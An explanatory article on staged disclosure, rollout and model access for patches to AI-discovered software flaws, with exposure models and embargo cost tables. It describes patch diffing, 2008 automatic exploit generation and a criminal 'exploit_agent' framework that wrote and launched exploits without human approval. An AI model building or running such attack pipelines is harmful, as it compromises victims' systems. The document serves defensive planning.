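# Staged deployment of fixes for AI-discovered software vulnerabilities

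## Vulnerabilities, patches and the three things that can be staged

Staged deployment of a software fix means giving the fix, or the knowledge that a flaw exists, to some people and machines before others. Software makers and system administrators did this long before anyone used AI to look for flaws. AI has since made flaws easy to find. In Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations an especially capable model. These partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Checking the flaws, fixing them and installing the fixes did not speed up to match. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already identified these steps as the bottleneck in May, and in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that finding so many flaws had not yet reduced the risk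 enough.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is the code or procedure the attacker uses to take advantage of the flaw. A patch, or fix, is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Finding a vulnerability, developing an exploit and writing a patch are separate pieces of work, so a person can know of a vulnerability for months without having an exploit for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) points out that only a patch or an upgrade removes a vulnerability completely while keeping everything the software does. An administrator can also switch off the affected feature, which users then lose, or disconnect the machine from the network, which leaves the flaw in place.

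### One flaw, from discovery to the last machine

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a free software library that opens image files. Copies of it are in a popular version of the Linux operating system, on a web-hosting company's servers, in a photo app and in a hospital's scanners. Years ago, a programmer forgot to check the size of incoming images, so anyone who sends the right malformed file can take control of the machine that opens it.

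For years nobody attacks through this mistake, because nobody knows about it, or nobody who does has said so. Then a researcher uses an AI model to search the library's code and finds it. The researcher now has a zero-day, a flaw with no public patch. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. The researcher could now attack, and so could anyone who found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. Rediscovery, when a second party independently finds a flaw that is still secret, is a real possibility. Two security firms separately found one of the flaws in the web programming language PHP that became public in October 2026.

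The researcher reproduces the flaw to confirm that it is real and judges how much damage it could do. In CERT/CC's scheme, whoever receives the report does this validation. Maintainers still validate the reports they receive, but they have had to deal with many poor AI-written ones, so Anthropic usually reproduces its model's findings, or has an outside firm do so, before reporting them.

The finder then sends a private message to the library's maintainers. This begins coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing later on an agreed schedule. CERT/CC describe the participants as repeatedly asking what to do with what they know and who else needs to know it, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. Usually the parties also accept an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw and its fix secret until a set date. Custom guides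 the choice of date, and Anthropic gives the industry's convention as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the patch arrives sooner. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left the company's own deadlines open-ended by default, because OpenAI expected AI to find more and harder bugs, some of which would take longer to repair properly.

Around this time, someone reserves a CVE number, which will become the flaw's public identifier. For vulnerabilities in its own products, OpenAI often reserves the number once it has confirmed the problem and started on a fix, and keeps the number private until disclosure.

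The maintainers write the patch in a private copy of the code, because open-source projects normally work where anyone can watch. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* includes private patch development among its standard preparations. The maintainers also test for regressions, which are things that worked before the patch and fail after it, and may warn a few organisations on an embargo list. By this stage, the people who could attack include the researcher, the maintainers, everyone on that list and anyone who has learned of the vulnerability through them. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties join and as the embargo lasts longer.

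On publication day, the maintainers release the new version with an advisory, and the CVE entry becomes public. The flaw is now an n-day, meaning its patch is public but not every machine has it yet. Most defenders and most attackers can now act on the flaw for the first time.

A patch shows exactly where the mistake was. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the library, and the only difference here is a size check added to one function out of thousands. An attacker then only has to work out what goes wrong without that check, instead of searching the whole library. The comparison is harder with commercial software, because the attacker sees machine code rather than source code, but the altered parts still stand out. Maintainers can't avoid this by releasing the patch quietly, because attackers receive it along with every other user. The customary 45-day wait between releasing a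 patch and publishing the full technical details therefore delays only people who cannot read the patch for themselves.

AI agents make that group smaller. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so embargoes in open-source projects protect less than they did. The usual measure here is time to exploit, which runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack and is negative if the attack came first.

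Installing the patch is the slow part. The hosting company updates its servers the same night, and most of the Linux users follow over the next few weeks. The photo app's developer has to notice that the app contains the library, rebuild the app and wait for people's phones to update. The hospital may have to wait before patching its scanners. Souppaya and Scarfone note that makers of safety-critical equipment may have to test and certify an update first, and that a customer who goes ahead alone may lose the warranty and any further support. One of the scanners is so old that its maker no longer issues patches, so the hospital can at best isolate it. Such delays are not unusual. IAPS cite a survey in which only 15% of organisations running operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as power and water supply, applied patches at least monthly.

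Anyone with an exploit can attack a machine until it is patched. Exposure is the number of unpatched systems added up over the time attackers can exploit them. A thousand servers open to attack for three days contribute 3,000 machine-days, as do ten scanners open to attack for 300 days. Patching the last few difficult machines can therefore reduce exposure as much as patching the many easy ones quickly.

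### Who holds back what

Defenders can stage the handling of such a flaw at three points. At each point, different people decide, and they hold back something different.

| | Who decides | What they hold back | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged disclosure | The software's maintainers, with the finder and other partners | Knowledge of the flaw, and its fix | Everyone outside a chosen circle, until publication |
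| Staged rollout | Whoever runs the machines, or a vendor that sends out updates itself | Installation of the patch | Machines later in the queue |
| Staged model access | The company that develops the AI model | The most capable model, or its use with fewer restrictions | Everyone the company has not vetted |

Staged disclosure gives organisations time to prepare. A Linux distributor that hears of the image flaw three weeks early can adapt the fix for older releases that many customers still run. A security vendor can write a virtual patch, a filter that blocks attacks on the flaw without changing the flawed software. Staged disclosure suits flaws that affect many products at once. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed for such flaws in October 2026. Under this proposal, who hears early would depend on an organisation's role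 in protecting others, the time it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Each recipient would get only the information its job requires, which might be traces of an attack to look for in network logs or a working exploit.

This arrangement is uncomfortable for those left out, who run the same flawed software without knowing it. Each extra recipient could also leak the flaw, and even a small leak may be enough, since OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". If details get out, or if attackers are already using the flaw, there is little reason to wait until the agreed date. CERT/CC treats active exploitation as a strong reason to publish earlier.

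Staged rollout limits the harm a faulty patch can do. A bad update can stop a business as thoroughly as an intruder can, and testing reduces that risk but gives attackers more time. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend installing a routine patch first on a small group of machines, called "canaries", and widening the rollout if nothing serious breaks. For a large organisation, they outline a first round of a few days among system administrators and other technical staff, then a few weeks among volunteers elsewhere. In an emergency, they would keep the canaries but shorten the wait to between a few minutes and a few hours. They also want organisations to force installation once a grace period ends, because machines that have skipped routine patches are harder to fix in a crisis, when the urgent patch often depends on the earlier ones.

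In staged model access, an AI company holds back a capability rather than information about a particular flaw or patch, and defenders hope for a head start in finding unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills that help a security team find and repair a vulnerability also help a criminal exploit it. The company's generally available models therefore block most security work, with fewer blocks for professionals who pass a check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three levels. The lowest covers defensive tasks such as analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. The highest covers authorised attack tests on systems like power grids, and the US government helps review applicants. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Daybreak, which SiliconANGLE describes as removing many of the filters that normally block security-related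 requests.

The head start is unlikely to last. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as the one it was restricting, and IAPS, writing about the same model, cited an estimate that Chinese systems were about seven months behind American ones. IAPS also worried that the first group consisted mainly of large technology firms and appeared to leave out the big makers of industrial control equipment. Finding a flaw during the head start is also only the first step, as in the image library example. People still have to report the flaw, write a patch and install it.

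### Before and after publication

These practices differ in whether the delay comes before or after the patch is published, and most of the difficulty with staging comes from that difference. If the hosting company learns of the image flaw under embargo and sets its servers to reject malformed files, they are already protected when an attacker reads the patch on publication day. If the company hears nothing in advance and starts a week of testing on a tenth of its servers on publication day, the other nine-tenths remain vulnerable that week to anyone who has studied the fix.

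Staging a fix before publication can protect systems before most attackers know there is a flaw to look for, while staging it after publication leaves some systems vulnerable when attackers are learning fastest. But an embargo doesn't stop an attacker who already knows about the flaw, and each week that maintainers wait for a slow recipient is another week in which someone else may rediscover it. After publication, installing the patch everywhere at once removes the delay but exposes every server to any fault in the patch.

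Some of the testing can be done before disclosure, when it is safer. A distributor that tests the patch on its own systems during the embargo has fewer problems left to find afterwards and can run a shorter rollout. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes such early work in the PHP case, where the security firms Wiz and Cloudflare were among those helping to prepare protections before disclosure. But only organisations told of the flaw during the embargo can prepare this way, and the photo app's developer and the hospital first hear of it on the same day as the attackers.

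## How quickly a published fix is turned into an attack

An attacker who starts work on publication day has the advisory and both the vulnerable and fixed versions of the image library. Using these to build a file that takes over a machine requires several steps, some much harder than others.

The attacker first has to find the change that matters. That was easy with the image library, whose new release changed a single function. But many releases mix a security fix with new features, cleanup and unrelated bug fixes, and maintainers may keep the advisory vague on purpose. The attacker then has to work out what the old code got wrong and whether an outsider can reach the mistake. A missing check does little harm in code that never handles outside data. The next step is to write the exploit. Crashing a program is usually far easier than making it reliably run an attacker's commands on the many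 versions and configurations that victims have, and modern operating systems include defences meant to stop a crash from becoming anything worse.

AI most clearly shortens the time attackers spend reading patches and related material. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, suggested in September 2026 that attackers may find it easier to have language models study patches, advisories and proof-of-concept code (code that demonstrates a flaw) than to discover new zero-days, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The group reasoned that the material to study for a patched flaw is finite, according to Riley (2026) in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. A search for a zero-day has no such limit and may find nothing.

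Agents can help with the later steps too. An agent can draft an exploit, test it, and revise it when it fails, which is slow and repetitive work for a person. An attacker with such an agent also has less need to choose which patches are worth a week of a specialist's time, and this may matter as much as the speed. Obscure software used to be partly protected because few skilled people studied its updates, and that protection probably weakens once agents can study all of them.

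### Generating exploits automatically in 2008

Researchers automated part of this work long before language models could write code. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues defined the problem as taking a program and its patched version and generating an exploit for the flaw the patch fixes, without knowing beforehand what the flaw is. They generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches distributed through Windows Update. The work took minutes, according to *Thoughts on Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2009), a reader's summary of the paper.

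According to the same summary, the technique handled only patches that add a check on the program's input. Such a patch nearly describes the attack. If a new version of an image library rejects any file with a stated width above 10,000 pixels, then the old version mishandled those files, and a computer can search for an input that fails the new check. A patch that reorganises how a program stores its data, or changes who may log in, offers no such simple condition to search for.

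Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) criticized the paper as overstated because what Brumley and colleagues called an exploit was not a working one. Hackers were already studying patches by hand, and it took them many steps to get from a patch to a working exploit. The new technique automated one of those steps, and only in certain cases.

Brumley and colleagues had conceded that their techniques might not always work, but they argued that defenders should plan for capable attackers and treat automatic exploit generation as already practical, particularly where a vendor staggers its patches over a long period. Errata Security probably described the situation in 2008 more accurately. But a vendor expects to use an update system for many years, and the more cautious assumption has proved a good basis for designing one, because attackers now use language models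 to attempt the steps that the 2008 technique left to people.

### Google's count of exploited flaws

Measuring how often attackers use published fixes requires counting real cases rather than running experiments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compared disclosed vulnerabilities with those known to have been exploited, using data from January 2025 to August 2026. The report divided the exploited flaws into zero-days and n-days, rated flaws for risk on Google's own scale, and marked the ones that AI had probably found.

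Vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino (2026) in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Exploitation also rose, though from a very small base. The table combines Mascellino's monthly averages with totals from Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. The n-day row is the difference between the two rows above it.

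| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws, total | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| N-days per month | about 2.5 | about 7 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high risk | 28 | 75 |

Google attributed most of the growth to n-days. Attackers exploited about seven n-days a month on average, up from two or three, while the monthly average for zero-days rose by about three. Google also rated more than half of the exploited flaws high risk in 2026, up from fewer than a quarter in 2025. According to Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at the unit quoted by Greig, that rating means an exploit would do notable, direct damage, work reliably, and usually work on a wide scale.

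The figures give weaker support to the idea that AI caused the rise. Google said only that "it is possible" that attackers were using language models in this way, and a count of exploited flaws doesn't show how each exploit was written. Attackers also had about twice as many newly disclosed flaws to choose from in August as in January, which could explain part of the increase even if their tools hadn't improved. If defenders used AI to find many of those flaws, AI would still be partly responsible for the increase.

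The study's main example of rapid attack is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Hacktron AI, an autonomous research agent, discovered the flaw, which let anyone run commands on affected systems without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. They stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on victims' machines. The fact that AI found the flaw does not show that AI wrote the exploits. Mascellino notes that Google treated the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early indicator, not yet a trend.

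The flaws that AI finds look more useful to attackers than other flaws. Half of those that Google attributed to AI allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine over a network, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low, compared with 28% medium and 69% low for the others. That leaves about 3% of each group for higher ratings, so the AI-found flaws were more likely to be medium risk but no more likely to be rated above that.

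Google's analysts thought the pattern largely reflected what researchers tell their agents to examine. A team that focuses on login systems and server software will find more dangerous flaws than one that examines everything. The classification is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery and cloud companies often repair AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. The study is therefore better evidence about the flaws researchers have been publishing than about what AI would find if run on all software equally.

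Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the security firm VulnCheck found attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws. One VulnCheck researcher thought that AI was still helping vulnerability research more than exploitation. The 1% exploitation rate is roughly four times the rate Google found for all flaws disclosed in 2026. However, the two firms keep separate lists, and attackers probably prefer more serious flaws regardless of who discovered them.

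### A framework built to read patches

On 16 November, seven weeks after the September study, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presented direct evidence of attackers automating the whole process. Google's analysts had found a framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The framework combined several AI agents and used both leading commercial models and models running on the operator's own hardware.

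The framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it without human approval. The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the configuration file were in Russian, but Google did not attribute the operation to a particular group or state.

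Google concluded that attackers had used the framework against real targets. Riley notes that the unit's previous quarterly report, in early September, had recorded no fully autonomous attack pipelines in use. News reports differ on how much of the attack was automated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion that AI ran with no human at any stage. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes narrower automation, in which the discovery and exploitation of flaws needed no human.

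The narrower description is safer, because the evidence supports real use by at least one operator but the scale is hard to judge. The stolen data shows that the operator broke into real organisations, but the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, and some of the data could have come from break-ins that had nothing to do with a patch. The project was labelled a "pilot" in its configuration file, and a person had set up the system and given it access to the models.

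Other attackers automate smaller parts of an intrusion. Markovic reports that several groups have adopted open-source frameworks written for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of these, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. The frameworks can exploit simple flaws and change tactics as the target responds. Google found that they "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and code that make the attacks easier to detect. Its analysts expect this advantage for defenders to shrink as the models improve.

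Much of the exploit code that AI produces doesn't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits for the PHP flaws appeared within days of the October patches, and Otto describes most of them as nonfunctional and probably AI-generated. VulnCheck's staff, who review public exploit code, had seen the same thing over the summer. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that they had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August, which was 87% of their total for 2025 and a pace about 40% above that year's. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for prominent flaws, but the usual reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit code.

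These fakes waste defenders' time, because someone has to test an exploit to learn that it doesn't work. They also make the date of the first claimed exploit an unreliable measure of attackers' speed, since a fake may be posted days before anyone has a working exploit.

### What "time to exploit" leaves out

In late August 2026, attackers exploited a combination of two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers before a patch existed. Within a day of disclosure, the security firm Huntress and other researchers had used language models to produce their own working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a much larger campaign hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, which monitors attack traffic across the internet, tracked this campaign, and Riley reports that the attackers probably also built their exploits with language models. In one case, they went from initial access to control of the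 victim's whole network within minutes.

The time to exploit for PaperCut is therefore negative if counted to the first attack, one day if counted to the first working exploit that researchers built from the disclosure, and four days if counted to the mass campaign. An organisation that the August attackers had singled out could not have patched in time. Most of the hundreds that the later campaign hit had four days to patch, and an administrator who patched on the second day would have been ahead of it. The BeyondTrust flaw followed a similar course on a smaller scale. One group of attackers was exploiting it on or before the fourth day, and six were by the seventh.

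People also disagree about when to start counting. A vendor sometimes releases a patch first and publishes an advisory later, so the time since the patch and the time since disclosure can differ by weeks. Definitions of "zero-day" vary too. Google Threat Intelligence Group, like IAPS, counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, while Greig describes zero-days as flaws that attackers exploited before the vendor knew about them. If a researcher reports a flaw to the vendor in January, criminals exploit it in February and the vendor releases a patch in March, the flaw is a zero-day by Google's definition but not by Greig's.

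An average time to exploit can also mislead. Suppose attackers exploited two flaws 60 and 5 days before they were patched, and three others 2, 4 and 40 days after. The average is about minus 4 days, which suggests that patching is hopeless, even though defenders had at least two days to patch three of the five flaws. Leaving out the two zero-days raises the average to about plus 15 days, which is just as misleading, because a defender who waited two weeks to patch would be too late for two of the three remaining attacks. Analysts can avoid both problems by reporting zero-days separately and giving the share of the other flaws that attackers exploited within a day, a week and a month.

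The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026). Attackers exploited a React flaw "just days after disclosure", according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). The 71% is a share of exploited flaws, not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw within a week. Google observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. If both rates held for the same 10,000 flaws, attackers would exploit about 23 of them, about 16 within the first week.

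The true number is likely to be higher than 23, because some attacks go unseen and attackers will first exploit some of 2026's flaws in later years. This delay also distorts comparisons of speed between years. An analyst who looks in August at flaws disclosed in July can see only the attacks that came quickly, so recent flaws tend to appear to be exploited faster than they really are. A fair comparison would follow each year's flaws for the same length of time.

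The low rate is little comfort unless administrators can tell which flaws attackers will choose. Fourteen percent of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 were in edge and security appliances, the devices that sit between an organisation's network and the internet, and Google rated over 65% of those flaws high or critical risk. Administrators who patch these devices first will remove much of the danger with a small part of the work. It is harder to decide what to patch first among ordinary applications, and administrators who wait for the first reported attack risk being the first victim.

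### The attacks that patching cannot prevent

Faster patching cannot stop the first attack on a zero-day, because no patch exists yet. By Google's averages, zero-days made up about 60% of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2026. A patch still helps against later attackers, as the PaperCut case illustrates, but it may come too late for the first victims, even if they install it. When Citrix fixed two exploited zero-days in its NetScaler network appliances in September, Charles Carmakal, the chief technology officer of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, told customers to look for intruders before they upgraded. "Patching alone may not eradicate the threat actor from your environment," he wrote in a post that Mascellino quotes.

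AI can help attackers here too. In May 2026, Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first zero-day exploit it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a wide scale, but Google thought its discovery of the exploit may have prevented this.

Zero-days nevertheless made up a smaller share of exploited flaws in 2026 than in 2025, when they accounted for roughly three-quarters. More zero-days were exploited than the year before, but the number of exploited n-days grew faster, so prompt patching could in principle have prevented a larger share of the exploitation. The decline in the zero-day share may not last. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, twice the year's monthly average, but one month is too little to tell whether attackers had begun to find many more flaws themselves.

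## How staging changes the number of systems exposed

How much harm a fast exploit does depends on how many systems are still unpatched when it arrives. A simple model combines the two and puts the costs and benefits of staging in the same unit. Suppose $N$ systems run the flawed software. Let $t$ be the number of days since the patch came out, $u(t)$ the share of systems still unpatched on day $t$, and $a(t)$ the chance that attackers compromise any given unpatched system on that day. The expected number of compromises is then about

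$$N \int_0^\infty a(t)\,u(t)\,dt$$

The integral adds up the days from publication onwards. On each day, $N \times u(t)$ systems are open to attack, and attackers take over a fraction $a(t)$ of them. If that fraction stays constant once an exploit exists, the total is that fraction multiplied by the exposure in machine-days.

All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. A million systems run the software, attackers compromise 0.1% of the unpatched ones a day once they have an exploit, and the unpatched share halves every 20 days. With an exploit from day $T$ onwards, the integral works out to

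$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times \frac{20}{\ln 2} \times 2^{-T/20}$$

The fraction in the middle, about 28.9, is the average number of days a system stays unpatched. An exploit on day 10 leads to about 20,400 compromises and an exploit on day 0 to about 28,900, so attackers who have an exploit ten days sooner compromise about 8,500 more systems. If 60% of the systems already had the patch before publication, the day-0 figure would fall by about 17,300 to about 11,500, a reduction about twice as large as the effect of the ten-day difference.

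Faster installation helps even more. If the unpatched share halved every four days instead of every 20, an exploit on day 0 would lead to about 5,800 compromises. Defenders would have to delay the exploit by 46 days to get the same result without faster installation.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, built a similar model from published data and reached a similar conclusion. For flaws that became public before a patch existed, they combined the time vendors took to write a patch, the time users took to install it and the time until someone wrote an exploit. Installation was by far the slowest step, with half the systems patched after about 100 days. The share of systems that were both unpatched and exploitable peaked at 41% on day 55 and was still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly barely changed this curve, but installing them five times faster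 lowered it a great deal, even when attackers were assumed to have an exploit immediately. Lohn and Jackson did not estimate how many of the exploitable systems attackers would reach, which is what $a(t)$ adds.

### The price of secrecy

Patching 60% of systems before publication means telling many people about the flaw while everyone else is still vulnerable. Suppose the embargo lasts 35 days, the flaw leaks on the first day and nobody notices. If attackers then compromise systems at the same 0.1% a day, the leak leads to about 35,000 compromises. Early patching prevents about 17,300, so it reduces the expected number of compromises only if the chance of such a leak is below 17,300 divided by 35,000, or about one half.

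This break-even chance depends heavily on the details of the embargo. The table compares each arrangement with publishing the patch as soon as it is ready.

| Illustrative embargo | Compromises saved if nothing leaks | Extra compromises if the flaw leaks | Break-even chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 days, leak on the first day, nobody notices | 17,300 | 35,000 | 49% |
| 35 days, leak equally likely on any day | 17,300 | 17,500 on average | 99% |
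| 14 days, only 30% of systems patched early, leak on the first day | 8,700 | 14,000 | 62% |
| 35 days, but maintainers publish seven days after a leak, with 20% patched | 17,300 | 18,500 | 93% |
| 35 days, leak on the first day, but without a leak attackers need ten days after publication | 12,200 | 38,400 | 32% |

A shorter embargo limits the damage from a leak but gives recipients less time to patch. If they could still reach 60% of systems in 14 days, early patching would prevent more compromises than a leak would cause, even if a leak were certain. Publishing early after a leak works nearly as well. It results in about 30,100 total compromises, compared with 28,900 from publishing at the start and about 46,500 from waiting the full 35 days. But maintainers can only end an embargo early if they find out about the leak, and an attacker who has obtained the flaw has a strong incentive to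 hide that.

The last row of the table shows that fast exploitation makes early patching more attractive. When attackers need ten days to study a patch, ordinary users have some time to install it, so a head start is worth less. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on releasing AI models, argues that disclosure timing is ceasing to protect defenders, leaving them only the head start they get from having a newer AI model than their attackers. This seems too strong, since a system that has the patch on publication day is safe from the published flaw however quickly attackers can read the patch.

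AI also makes secrets harder to keep, though. In this model a rediscovery does the same damage as a leak, and The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux embargo that broke within hours. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw, independently of the others, 68 recipients are enough to reach the 49% break-even in the first row, and at 2% each, 34 are enough. So a maintainer should consider how many systems each extra recipient will protect, because one that protects few adds almost as much risk as one that protects many.

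All of this assumes that someone will eventually publish the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites Eric Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software, and questioned whether the benefit outweighs the attacks that follow disclosure. In the example, publishing leads to as many compromises as 29 days of secret attacks on every system. Fixing a flaw that nobody else would have found for many years could therefore do more harm than good. This objection was stronger when finding such flaws required scarce experts, and it weakens as more people can search the same code with similar models.

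### When to install a patch

After publication, the harm from delay is easier to predict. If everyone waits seven days before starting to install the patch and attackers already have an exploit, all million systems stay vulnerable for an extra week, which leads to about 7,000 additional compromises. Even if the exploit arrives on day 10, the same wait leads to about 5,600, because systems that would have been patched by then are still vulnerable. A single organisation that can patch everything in a day can test for seven days without additional compromises, as long as it is right about when the exploit will arrive.

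Waiting a week to test a patch is worth the 7,000 compromises it allows if testing prevents enough outages. Suppose there is a one in 50 chance that the patch breaks every system, and a week of testing would reveal the fault. Testing then prevents 20,000 outages on average. If an outage does as much harm as a compromise, waiting is much better, but if a compromise does ten times as much harm, installing the patch at once is better. Owners can reduce the number of compromises by patching the most exposed machines immediately while testing on others.

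Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, set out this choice for a single administrator. They recommended patching at the earliest time $t$ when

$$p_{\text{fail}}(t)\,e_{\text{recover}} + e_{\text{patch}} \le p_{\text{breach}}(t)\,e_{\text{breach}}$$

Here $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has reported yet, and $p_{\text{breach}}$ is the chance of a break-in if the administrator does not patch. The three $e$ terms are the costs of recovering from a bad patch, installing the patch and recovering from a break-in. Over time, $p_{\text{fail}}$ falls as other people try the patch, and $p_{\text{breach}}$ rises as attack tools spread.

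Beattie and colleagues examined 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001 to estimate how often patches were faulty. Twenty-four had no patch. Of the other 112, vendors revised or withdrew the patches for 20, or about 18%. Shostack, a co-author, later summarized this on a mailing list as about one patch in six, with most replacements coming within about 30 days. Half the warnings about bad patches came within 17.5 days, but a few took far longer, including one that took 500 days, which raised the average to 64. Vendors had to revise three of the replacements again.

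Beattie and colleagues found that the curve of reported faults flattened after 10 days and again after 30, and they suggested these as good times to patch. They had no usable figures for the chance of a break-in, because many victims never reported attacks and the chance varied from site to site, so the 10- and 30-day results are based only on the quality of patches. The paper acknowledges that the bends in the curve could also be due to chance, since the sample included only 20 bad patches.

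Beattie and colleagues recommend patching when the two curves of expected cost cross, but total cost can be lowest on a different day. It is lowest when one more day of waiting adds as much break-in cost as it removes in bad-patch cost. Suppose, for illustration, that 18% of patches are bad and that people discover half of the remaining bad ones every 17.5 days. Waiting one day then lowers the chance of installing a bad patch by about 0.7 percentage points. If attackers compromise 0.1% of unpatched systems a day and a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch, that day also adds break-in risk equivalent to a one-percentage-point higher chance of installing a bad patch, so the administrator should patch immediately. If no exploit appears until day 10, waiting adds no break-in risk until then, and the best time to patch is day 10.

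Faster exploitation removes these free days, which changes the answer. In 2002, an administrator could reasonably spend ten of them watching for complaints. The Decoder reports that one person, with a language model's help, built a working exploit from patches to the web framework React in 30 minutes. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, gave federal agencies three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws, partly because attackers were using AI.

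The short deadline covers few flaws, since CISA (2026) also told agencies to defer work on lower-risk ones. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell within the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. This fits the model, in which $a(t)$ is close to zero when attackers are unlikely to use a flaw, so agencies have time to let others discover the faults in a patch.

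This works only if someone installs the patch early. Beattie and colleagues noted in passing that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. The same objection has been raised against "cooldowns", which are deliberate waits before installing new versions of software packages, to protect against attackers who slip malicious code into a release. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's examination of ten such attacks. In eight of them, the malicious version was a danger for less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have avoided most of the attacks. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait use everyone else as unpaid testers. It proposes that package repositories hold every new release in a queue before distributing it, as the Linux distribution Debian already does for two to ten days before a package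 reaches its testing version.

A queue is fairer for routine releases but works poorly for security fixes. Unless the repository kept the contents of a queued fix secret, attackers could study it for days before anyone could install it. GitHub's update tool now waits at least three days before proposing a routine new version but proposes security updates immediately (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

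### Sending a locked patch first

Brumley and colleagues looked for a way to get a fix to many machines early without revealing it. Update services spread downloads over time to avoid overloading their servers. Measurements of Windows Update showed that it took about 24 hours for 80% of machines to check for a new patch. An attacker who downloads the patch in the first minutes can therefore attack machines that have not yet had a chance to get it.

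They proposed encrypting the patch, sending it out over the usual period, and then broadcasting a short key that unlocks it. The patch might take a day to reach most machines, but the key is so small that they can all receive it at nearly the same moment. An attacker who holds the encrypted patch learns nothing from it until the key is released. If 60% of the million systems in the example had the locked patch and installed it as soon as the key arrived, there would be about 11,500 compromises. That is the same number as for early patching under embargo, but the vendor would not have had to trust any of those systems' owners with the secret.

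The gain depends on how fast attackers move on the first day. Spreading downloads evenly over 24 hours delays each system by half a day on average, which leads to only about 500 more compromises at a rate of 0.1% a day. Brumley and colleagues considered a much faster attack, citing the Slammer worm, a program that spread by itself, as evidence that an attacker with an exploit could reach most vulnerable machines within minutes. In an attack like that, nearly all the compromises could happen in the first few hours.

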